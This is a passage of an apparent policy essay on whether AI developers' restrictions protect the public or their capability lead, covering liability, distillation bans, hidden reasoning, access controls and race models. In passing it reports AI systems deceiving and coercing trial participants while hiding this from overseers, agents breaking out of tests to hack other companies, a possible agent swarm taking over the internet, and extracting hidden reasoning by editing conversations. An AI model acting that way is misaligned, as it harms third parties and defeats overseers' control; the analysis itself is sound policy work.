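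Frontier AI does not pass Hansson's test as easily as driving. Bystanders do not train frontier models, so they can't impose a matching risk on the developer. Hansson allows exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, and a developer could point to new medicines and cheaper services. But the system has to work to each exposed person's advantage, and an average gain does not show that it does. The exchange is unfair to someone who faces a greater danger from cyberattacks and sees none of the benefits. A developer could strengthen its case by compensating the people it injures, which would bring the arrangement closer to one they had reason to accept.

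### Rivals and fair competition

A developer whose customers leave for a rival is worse off, and its property may be worth less. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explained why this gives it no claim to protection. He held that harm to others is necessary to justify society's interference, but not always sufficient. Whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession, or comes first in a competitive examination, profits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Society allows such contests because people in general are better off when everyone may compete. Losers have no legal or moral right to be spared the loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

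Hansson's condition leads to the same result. A developer may lose customers to its rivals, but in exchange it may take theirs, and it chose to enter this system hoping to profit. So a rival's gain can harm the developer in the everyday sense without wronging it, and preventing that kind of harm is not enough to make a restriction a safety measure. There are exceptions. If a rival breaks into the developer's computers, for example, the developer can justly complain that the competition was unfair, even if no one else is in danger.

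Mill's argument depends on the factual claim that competition serves the general interest. Someone might deny this for frontier AI by arguing that developers who race each other take less care. If that is true, there may be a case for limiting competition, but it would rest on the danger to the public, not on the developer's own losses.

A developer usually does not wrong a rival by refusing to let it use a model. The rival has no more right to the model than a disappointed candidate has to the job. Nozick's rule about compensation does not help the rival either, since the refusal leaves it free to train its own model or buy one elsewhere. The case would be harder if a single developer controlled something that everyone in the field needed.

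Deception also changes the answer. When Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers in June 2026, a competitor paying for the model could object as a customer who had received less than it seemed. That is closer to the fraud on Mill's list, although Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, which weakens the charge. Behnam Neyshabur complains that withholding AI help slows science. That harm falls on the people who would have benefited from the research, so his complaint does not depend on whether a rival was wronged.

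### Why a developer takes too much risk

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion. If the disaster happens, a court can take at most the $1 trillion the firm is worth. The firm's expected payment is therefore $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion. The victims bear the other $9 billion in expected harm.

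If the release would bring in $3 billion of profit, the firm expects to gain $2 billion. But when the harm to everyone else is counted, the expected result for the world as a whole is a $7 billion loss. The firm also has too little reason to take precautions. A safeguard that cost $2 billion and removed the danger would spare other people $10 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $1 billion in expected payments.

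Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Here the firm faces a tenth of the cost because it is worth a tenth of the possible harm. That share stays the same if the chance of disaster falls to 1 in 1,000,000, but shrinks to a hundredth if the possible harm grows to $100 trillion. So the firm's incentives are worst for the largest disasters.

The example leaves out some things that could restrain the firm. Its executives may care about the victims, or live among them. A disaster might also ruin the business without any lawsuit, in which case the owners already have $1 trillion at stake and the threat of damages wouldn't deter them further. A full calculation would also include any benefits the model brings to the public that the developer can't collect as profit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that such benefits exist but thinks governments should reward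 them with grants, tax credits or prizes. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that developers should still face the cost of the risks they create.

### Liability for harm to third parties

Weil prefers to do this through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. In most American cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute points out that this is hard when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Porcaro compares AI to blasting with dynamite, where courts already apply this rule because some danger remains even when everyone takes precautions.

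Weil adds that negligence law gives companies a reason to adopt only well-established safety practices. Under strict liability, they would also profit from finding better ones. In the example, strict liability makes the firm more likely to pay its $1 trillion, but compensation for the remaining $9 trillion of harm still cannot be recovered from it.

Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In one example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages,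 so that the company pays for that risk while it still can.

This approach would work fully only if dangerous systems reliably failed in small ways first. If just one in four such systems ended up in court, the average company would pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts raised the damages to make up for the cases they never saw. Weil acknowledges that the approach works poorly if small failures are unlikely to come first. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation, which in this example would be 200 times. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and doubts that such a noisy signal would make companies more careful.

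A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. If it settled on 0.02% instead, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, usually before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study a real failure. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate any more reliable.

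Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before an accident. Under Weil's proposal, the required coverage would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer without an affordable policy or enough capital of its own could not release the model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also supports strict liability and compulsory insurance, but would cap what the developer owes, as in the nuclear power industry. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. Weil rejects the cap because the public would bear any losses above it. In the example, a $1 trillion cap would leave the gap unchanged, and a lower cap would widen it.

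*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government insure risks that private insurers can't and charge developers in advance according to their risk. A fee of $9 billion would close the gap in the example, since the firm would then face the whole $10 billion before the release. But the government would have to estimate the risk accurately, and its promise to pay would be worth nothing after human extinction.

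Three members of the House have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When the sponsors released an outline on 19 November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained in a statement from her office about companies whose models break out of tests and hack other companies' systems. The liability clause would most obviously apply to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would not help a developer that merely lost customers to a better model.

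As Hashim and colleagues describe the clause, it is less clear what happens when a criminal asks a model for malware and the model obeys. The criminal intended the result but the developer did not, so the answer depends on whose intention counts. Even with the clause, the largest harms would exceed what a firm could pay. The draft partly addresses this by letting the government block dangerous models before they hurt anyone. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

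Other bills differ in how much care a developer must take to avoid liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Unlike strict liability, this would excuse a careful developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers much more, shielding them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In the example, that could cut the firm's expected payment from $1 billion to nothing. The state senate sent the bill back to a committee in May 2026.

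Even a strict law would not cover every harm to third parties. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something that hurts people. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Anthropic's stated worry about Fable 5 involved fewer steps, with its model helping a less careful developer build a dangerous one, but the harm would still depend on another company's decisions. If courts would not make Anthropic pay for that harm either, fear of liability cannot explain why it restricted the model.

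## What a capability lead is and how developers protect it

Anthropic may have restricted Fable 5 to protect the public, but it may also have wanted to protect its capability lead. A capability lead is how far ahead a developer's best model is of its rivals' best models, usually measured in months.

Companies in most industries protect their leads, often lawfully. They keep trade secrets, and American law mostly lets them choose their customers, though a monopolist can sometimes break antitrust law by refusing to deal with a rival. AI developers do much the same. The dispute is over whether they should call these practices safety and justify them by citing danger to the public.

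### How evaluators measure a lead

Evaluators test many models in fields such as mathematics and programming and combine each model's results into one score. The research organization Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis each publish an index of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares American and Chinese models using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%.

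Evaluators express the lead in months by checking how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier American models. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lead was about six months. In cybersecurity, it matched a model that Anthropic had released in February, so the lead there was about four months.

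Some evaluators compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report such a comparison for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Comparison | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American over Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
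| Frontier over DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Closed over open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

The leading American developers are months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but a single developer's lead over its nearest rival is usually much shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Differences this small mean little because Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model can be several points.

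The measured size of a lead also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on high-school math competition problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. A test can't show which model is ahead if every good model gets nearly full marks. It is also harder for developers to train on the answers to a private test.

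In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was ahead of the best American models, just behind them or far behind them, depending on the measure. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third overall. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks.

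Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. The gap in time or effort may be larger than 3%, since the last few points on a benchmark can be the hardest to gain. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so these scores are not comparable with Kimi K3's score of 57 in July.

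Release dates can also understate a lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six to seven months by public release, then adds roughly two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally long before releasing them. The extra two months are a personal estimate, since outsiders can't test unreleased models.

### What a lead is worth

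The developer that is ahead can charge more because customers who need the best model have to buy from it. This advantage shrinks when a rival catches up. Axios reports that Kimi K3 finished above Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models while costing 40% less, and that its developer, Moonshot, planned to let companies download the model and run it themselves.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month from a model and has to cut its price by 40% to keep its customers when a rival releases a competing model. It loses $400 million a month, so delaying the rival by six months would be worth $2.4 billion, which the customers would pay through higher prices. This leaves out any new customers the lower price would attract, but it shows that much of what the developer loses is somebody else's gain.

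Even a short delay can be valuable because model rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth place by mid-September as American developers released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The rest of the loss falls on the developer and its investors. Third parties are worse off only if the follower's model is more dangerous to them, which can happen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, and never refused in ten tasks that involved building cyberattack tools. This danger comes from GLM-5.2's abilities and weak safeguards. If a more careful rival had caught up instead, the leader could have lost just as much money with much less risk to the public.

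### Bans on competing models

The cheapest way for a developer to protect its lead is to ban customers, by contract, from using its model to build competing ones. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions on use, which varied widely between companies. Developers often put the ban on competing models in their general terms of service instead, so counting only usage policies would miss some of these bans. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Lemley and Henderson, 2024) describes such bans as typical.

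Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains why the company tries to stop unauthorized distillation. It argues that systems trained this way can gain abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against cyberattacks and weapons development. The company's wider ban on competing models applies whether or not they pose such a danger.

Lemley and Henderson doubt that developers could enforce these bans in court. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, but American copyright protects the work of human authors, and a model's weights and answers come mostly from automated processes. Developers may therefore have no copyright to license. A contract can still bind the customer who accepted it, but not someone who gets the answers from that customer. Federal copyright law may also override a contract claim that amounts to a private copyright.

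Lemley and Henderson expect courts to be even less likely to enforce terms that ban competition than terms that ban harmful uses. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts. They see good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can discourage honest research and limit competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

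Not every developer has kept its ban. Meta's 2023 license for Llama 2 forbade using the model's answers to improve other large language models. In July 2024, Meta allowed this for Llama 3.1, provided the resulting models had names beginning with "Llama".

### Secrecy about how models work

A developer that can't rely on the courts has more reason to keep rivals from learning how its models work. In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that included extensive test results but omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more prominent reason at the time and that he expected safety to become more important.

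The two reasons can lead to different choices about whom to tell. Competition is a reason to keep the details from rivals, even careful ones, but it's a weaker reason to keep them from an academic who studies the model's risks under a confidentiality agreement. In the report, OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

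Secrecy about training is still common. Epoch AI's database labels its figure for the computing power used to train GPT-5 as speculative. OpenAI has become more open about some models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b. By publishing only the weaker model's weights, OpenAI gave up little of its lead. This was also more cautious than publishing GPT-5's weights, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

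### Hidden reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought, the steps o1 wrote out to work through a problem before answering, and showed users only a summary. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained that it might want to monitor this reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. For monitoring to work, OpenAI could not train the model to keep its reasoning polite or within the rules, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring.

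OpenAI left o1's reasoning untrained so that it could monitor it, but it could have done so without hiding the reasoning from users. The safety case for hiding it therefore depends on what users might read there. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company did not want other developers to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison, who builds software on these models, was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning.

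By late 2026, OpenAI was putting the danger to the public first. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* mentions intellectual property briefly but focuses on the risk that someone copies a model's cyber or biology skills into a model with weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra.

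The change of emphasis could be sincere, because models had become far better at cyberattacks since 2024, which made copying them more dangerous. But OpenAI was already hiding its models' reasoning when it gave competition as one of its reasons, so the newer argument doesn't account for why it started.

Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning. Programs that use Claude receive the encrypted reasoning and send it back with the next message so the model can continue its work. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. In 2026, Anthropic started to check that the earlier conversation was unchanged, first for new accounts and then, with Fable 5.2, for everyone. Developers with legitimate reasons to edit a conversation have to adapt their software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning. According to The Straits Times'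 *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic considers its protection of Claude's reasoning roughly as robust as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons.

Rivals can still learn a lot from what a model does. ChinaTalk points out that when Claude is used for programming, the user sees the files it edits and the tests it runs. A rival can train its own model on these actions and check the resulting code by running it.

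Hiding the reasoning can also make accidents harder to stop. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the chain of thought often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so a user who sees it may be able to stop the agent before it destroys something. OpenAI can still read the reasoning, but it doesn't know each customer's business and may not recognize a harmful step. For example, patients may be safer if hospital staff can see that an agent is planning to delete the hospital's records.

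### Controls on who may use a model

Developers can also try to keep competitors from using a model at all. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its programming interface. Someone at the organization had to show a government ID from a country that OpenAI serves. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use. An identity check can block law-abiding competitors as well as criminals.

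People can try to evade such checks by opening false accounts. Anthropic writes that distillation campaigns often use thousands of them, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to such campaigns. On several newer models, only the account that received encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can reuse that reasoning. This keeps a banned user from reusing old reasoning under a new name. It also protects any private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks.

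Regional bans are broader, because they exclude people based on where they are or who owns their company. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use in China and other unsupported regions to companies anywhere that were more than 50% owned by firms from those regions. It said that such companies might have to share data with their governments or help foreign militaries, and that they could use its models to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies. The military reason concerns harm to third parties, while the last is openly competitive. A year later, people were still getting around the ban. ChinaTalk describes a gray market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through servers abroad.

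A developer can also cut off a specific rival's access to its models. On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms of service by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice and helped improve safety, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models that they had run earlier that summer.

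Anthropic said it was enforcing a contract against a competitor and did not claim to be protecting the public. It kept access open for safety evaluations, treating them as a separate matter. Less than a year later, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models and called the limit a safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the passage.

Even perfect control over access would not stop followers from learning from the leader. They can copy methods the leader has shown to work, and ChinaTalk notes that they can often buy the same training data a few months later for much less. Researchers also publish and talk to one another.

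### Safety research kept private

Developers also study how to make models safer, and a method that works can be a commercial advantage. If a developer keeps the method to itself to protect its lead, a rival may release a model that harms third parties in ways the method could have prevented.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, concludes that leading developers keep some safety research private. It offers possible reasons with much less confidence. A company may want to be the only one that can offer the reliable models business customers value. It may also want a head start on complying with stricter laws, or prefer not to publicize a method it considers too expensive to use.

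Work can also go unpublished for innocent reasons. Publishing takes time, which the essay suggests probably accounts for much of the unpublished work. Details of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, so withholding them protects the public. Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, began as a way to make models follow human wishes and then helped make chatbots profitable. Publishing such a method may help a developer's rivals build models that are both safer and more capable.

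Employees of AI developers give different accounts of how much safety research their companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was public. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risks. These accounts may all be accurate, since French-Owen was thinking mainly of practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Two Anthropic researchers said that colleagues were largely free to publish, and one described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially. A few people's impressions can't establish how much useful work stays private.

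Google DeepMind limits publication more formally. The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said it had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The embargo could cover a safety method, though it does not single out safety research. Six months is about as long as the American lead over Chinese models, so a Chinese developer might get the method around the time its own models needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are often as capable as Google's, would need it immediately.

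Self-driving cars provide stronger evidence. For a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry, who regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than as knowledge for the public good. Companies were reluctant to share even their crash data. But regulators can keep unsafe cars off the road, so a company needs to know how to make a car safe before it can sell one. AI developers can usually release a model without proving that it is safe, so they have had less to gain from keeping safety knowledge secret. Stricter rules would make models safer but could also give developers more reason to keep their methods secret.

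In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. From what the companies have made public, the agreement does not appear to cover methods for dealing with them.

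## The argument that keeping a lead makes the public safer

A developer gives up little by sharing warnings with competitors, but it could lose its lead by sharing its methods or letting competitors use its best model however they like. It can defend a refusal to do either on safety grounds. If it is more careful than its rivals, the argument goes, the public is safer while it stays ahead. This is the most serious challenge to the distinction between safety measures and competitive restrictions, because if the argument is right, a restriction that protects the developer's lead also protects third parties.

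### The five premises

1. Careless development of powerful AI endangers third parties.
2. A lead gives its holder time to be careful.
3. This holder is more careful than its followers.
4. It will spend the lead on care.
5. The restriction preserves the lead at an acceptable cost.

Suppose two developers are each close to building a model that could help someone design a new pathogen. The careful one would test the model for three months and train it to refuse such requests, while the careless one would release it at once. If the careful developer is four months ahead, it can finish its tests, warn governments, publish its methods and still release first. If the two are level, the careless developer would take the market while the careful one is still testing, and would earn the money to build its next model. A restriction that keeps the careless developer behind would therefore protect the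 public, although the leader would also profit.

The argument needs all five premises. Even a careful leader protects nobody if its restriction doesn't slow down the careless rival.

### Where the argument comes from

Anthropic came close to making this argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which it later cited to justify the limit on Fable 5. The company worries about helping developers with weaker safeguards, and the report's section on "acceleration dynamics" describes how it may speed up other developers. They can train on its models' answers, which its terms forbid, or learn its methods from leaks and from studying its models. Its commercial success also draws investment and chip production into the whole industry.

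Anthropic added that it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But it may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It could also make advanced AI more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less prone to produce dangerous goals, and to arrive before chips are so plentiful that progress speeds up further. The only lead mentioned here is that of democratic countries, which Anthropic shares with its American rivals.

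The next section of the *Risk Report* says that being a frontier company lets Anthropic put extra effort into beneficial uses, make precautions cheap enough for others to adopt, and speak with more authority about what models can do. These are reasons for Anthropic to stay competitive, which requires less than being ahead, and the benefit from cheap precautions depends on rivals learning from Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote that it did not see its position as something "to be preserved at all costs".

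Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, later described the tension more explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a company can push others harder toward better practices if it leads, but that its lead also accelerates the field. Amodei denies that this strategy means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He comes closer to the lead argument when discussing foreign rivals, rejecting a pause partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second or joint first place, and that Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

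Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, treats a lead as time that a company can spend on precautions. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt ranks scenarios by how much political and corporate will there is to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. In the best one, a strong international agreement allows years of slower development. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead and spends much of that time on precautions. In Plan D, the leading company does not take the danger very seriously, and a handful of employees do what they can. A company is ahead in both plans, so C is better because the company is willing to give up its lead. Greenblatt measures the lead in Plan C against companies that are less willing to take such precautions, so an equally careful rival that catches up does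 not reduce the time available.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed, randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

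A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning is worth about 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the follower cuts its precautions and wins.

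Now suppose the leader chooses a caution level of 0.6, for a score of 0.2. To win, the follower would have to choose a level just below 0.3, and winning would be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader settles on 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster, because any more caution would give the follower a reason to overtake it.

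In general, when both teams know how large the lead is, the winner's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

This supports the lead argument. A restriction that widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the chance of disaster if enmity stays at 0.5. But the restriction may also raise enmity, because rivals may resent it or fear what the leader will do with its advantage. If enmity rises to about 0.67, the restriction leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, and if it rises to 0.8, disaster is more likely than before.

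More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because they narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Knowing about capabilities can also raise the risk. If no team knew anyone's capability, even its own, the chances would be 50% and 80%. The race is less dangerous when differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting precautions.

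The effect of information is awkward for AI developers because public rankings show everyone how close the race is. But a leader can't safely relax unless it knows it is well ahead, so keeping developers ignorant of their positions isn't an obvious remedy.

The model does not support the premise that the leader is more careful than its followers. Every team in it has the same values, and the leader takes precautions only because its lead lets it do so and still win. Putting the follower ahead by the same distance would be just as safe. The model also ends the race when one team wins, whereas a real follower releases its own AI system a few months later.

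### How much time a lead buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. No developer has a lead that long. Recent leads have not lasted much more than three months, and even the American lead over China is well under a year.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains the group's view that many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small, and that this slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

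A lead also gives the leader less time as development speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a follower also doubles its pace, it closes the same capability gap in half the time, so a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks.

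The argument gets more support from ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones, about twice the present gap. If the leader slows down, followers have fewer new methods and models to learn from, so the leader loses less than a month of its lead for each month it waits. But the estimate covers everything a follower can learn from, including published research, shared datasets and espionage, and a limit on what one model will help with addresses only part of that.

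The time also has to be useful to someone outside the company. Three months of testing makes the leader's own model safer, but the careless developer still releases its model eventually. The delay protects third parties from that model only if something changes in the meantime. The leader might use its own model to find and fix weaknesses in hospital computers, or governments might pass a law. The careless developer might also adopt the leader's precautions, but only if the leader shares them, and developers keep some of their safety research private.

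### Whether the leader is more careful

Almost no one in the dispute denies that careless development endangers third parties. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents that was more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and behaved as badly, might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

OpenAI, whose models carried out that attack, is one of the leading developers. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These cases support the premise that carelessness is dangerous, but they also show that the danger doesn't come only from developers who are behind. The leading developer has the most capable model, so its mistakes can do the most damage.

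Anthropic has allowed some outside checks on how careful it is. METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticized an internal survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work.

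Letting an outsider publish such criticism suggests that Anthropic takes care, although the errors suggest that its care has limits. Establishing that Anthropic is more careful than the developers behind it would require equally detailed information about them.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult. It examines safety policies that let a company relax its precautions if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. At least six of the thirteen organizations with published policies considered risk relative to competitors' models in some way. Anthropic, whose policy at the time was one of these, reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small if a competitor had already released such a model.

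Before relaxing its safeguards, a company would have to establish that the other model is capable enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies often lack the information to do this, because competitors may keep their safeguards secret and a model's behavior does not reveal all of them. Williams and colleagues add that companies may overrate their own precautions and underrate their competitors'. A leading company that calls its competitors careless could be making the same mistake.

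Even an accurate comparison with a competitor's model can be misleading. If one model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to it. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. A criminal might not know about the competitor's weaker model, or might gain something by using both. If every company accepts a small increase in risk because others have done so, the least careful company sets the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

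Policies like these make the leader's caution depend on its lead. If a careless rival catches up, the leader may lower its own standards, which is a reason to want it to stay ahead. But its caution then comes partly from its position, as in the race model, so a different company in the same position might be just as cautious.

### Promises to spend the lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although from October 2024 the policy also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival neglected them. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued development, "the developers with the weakest protections would set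 the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

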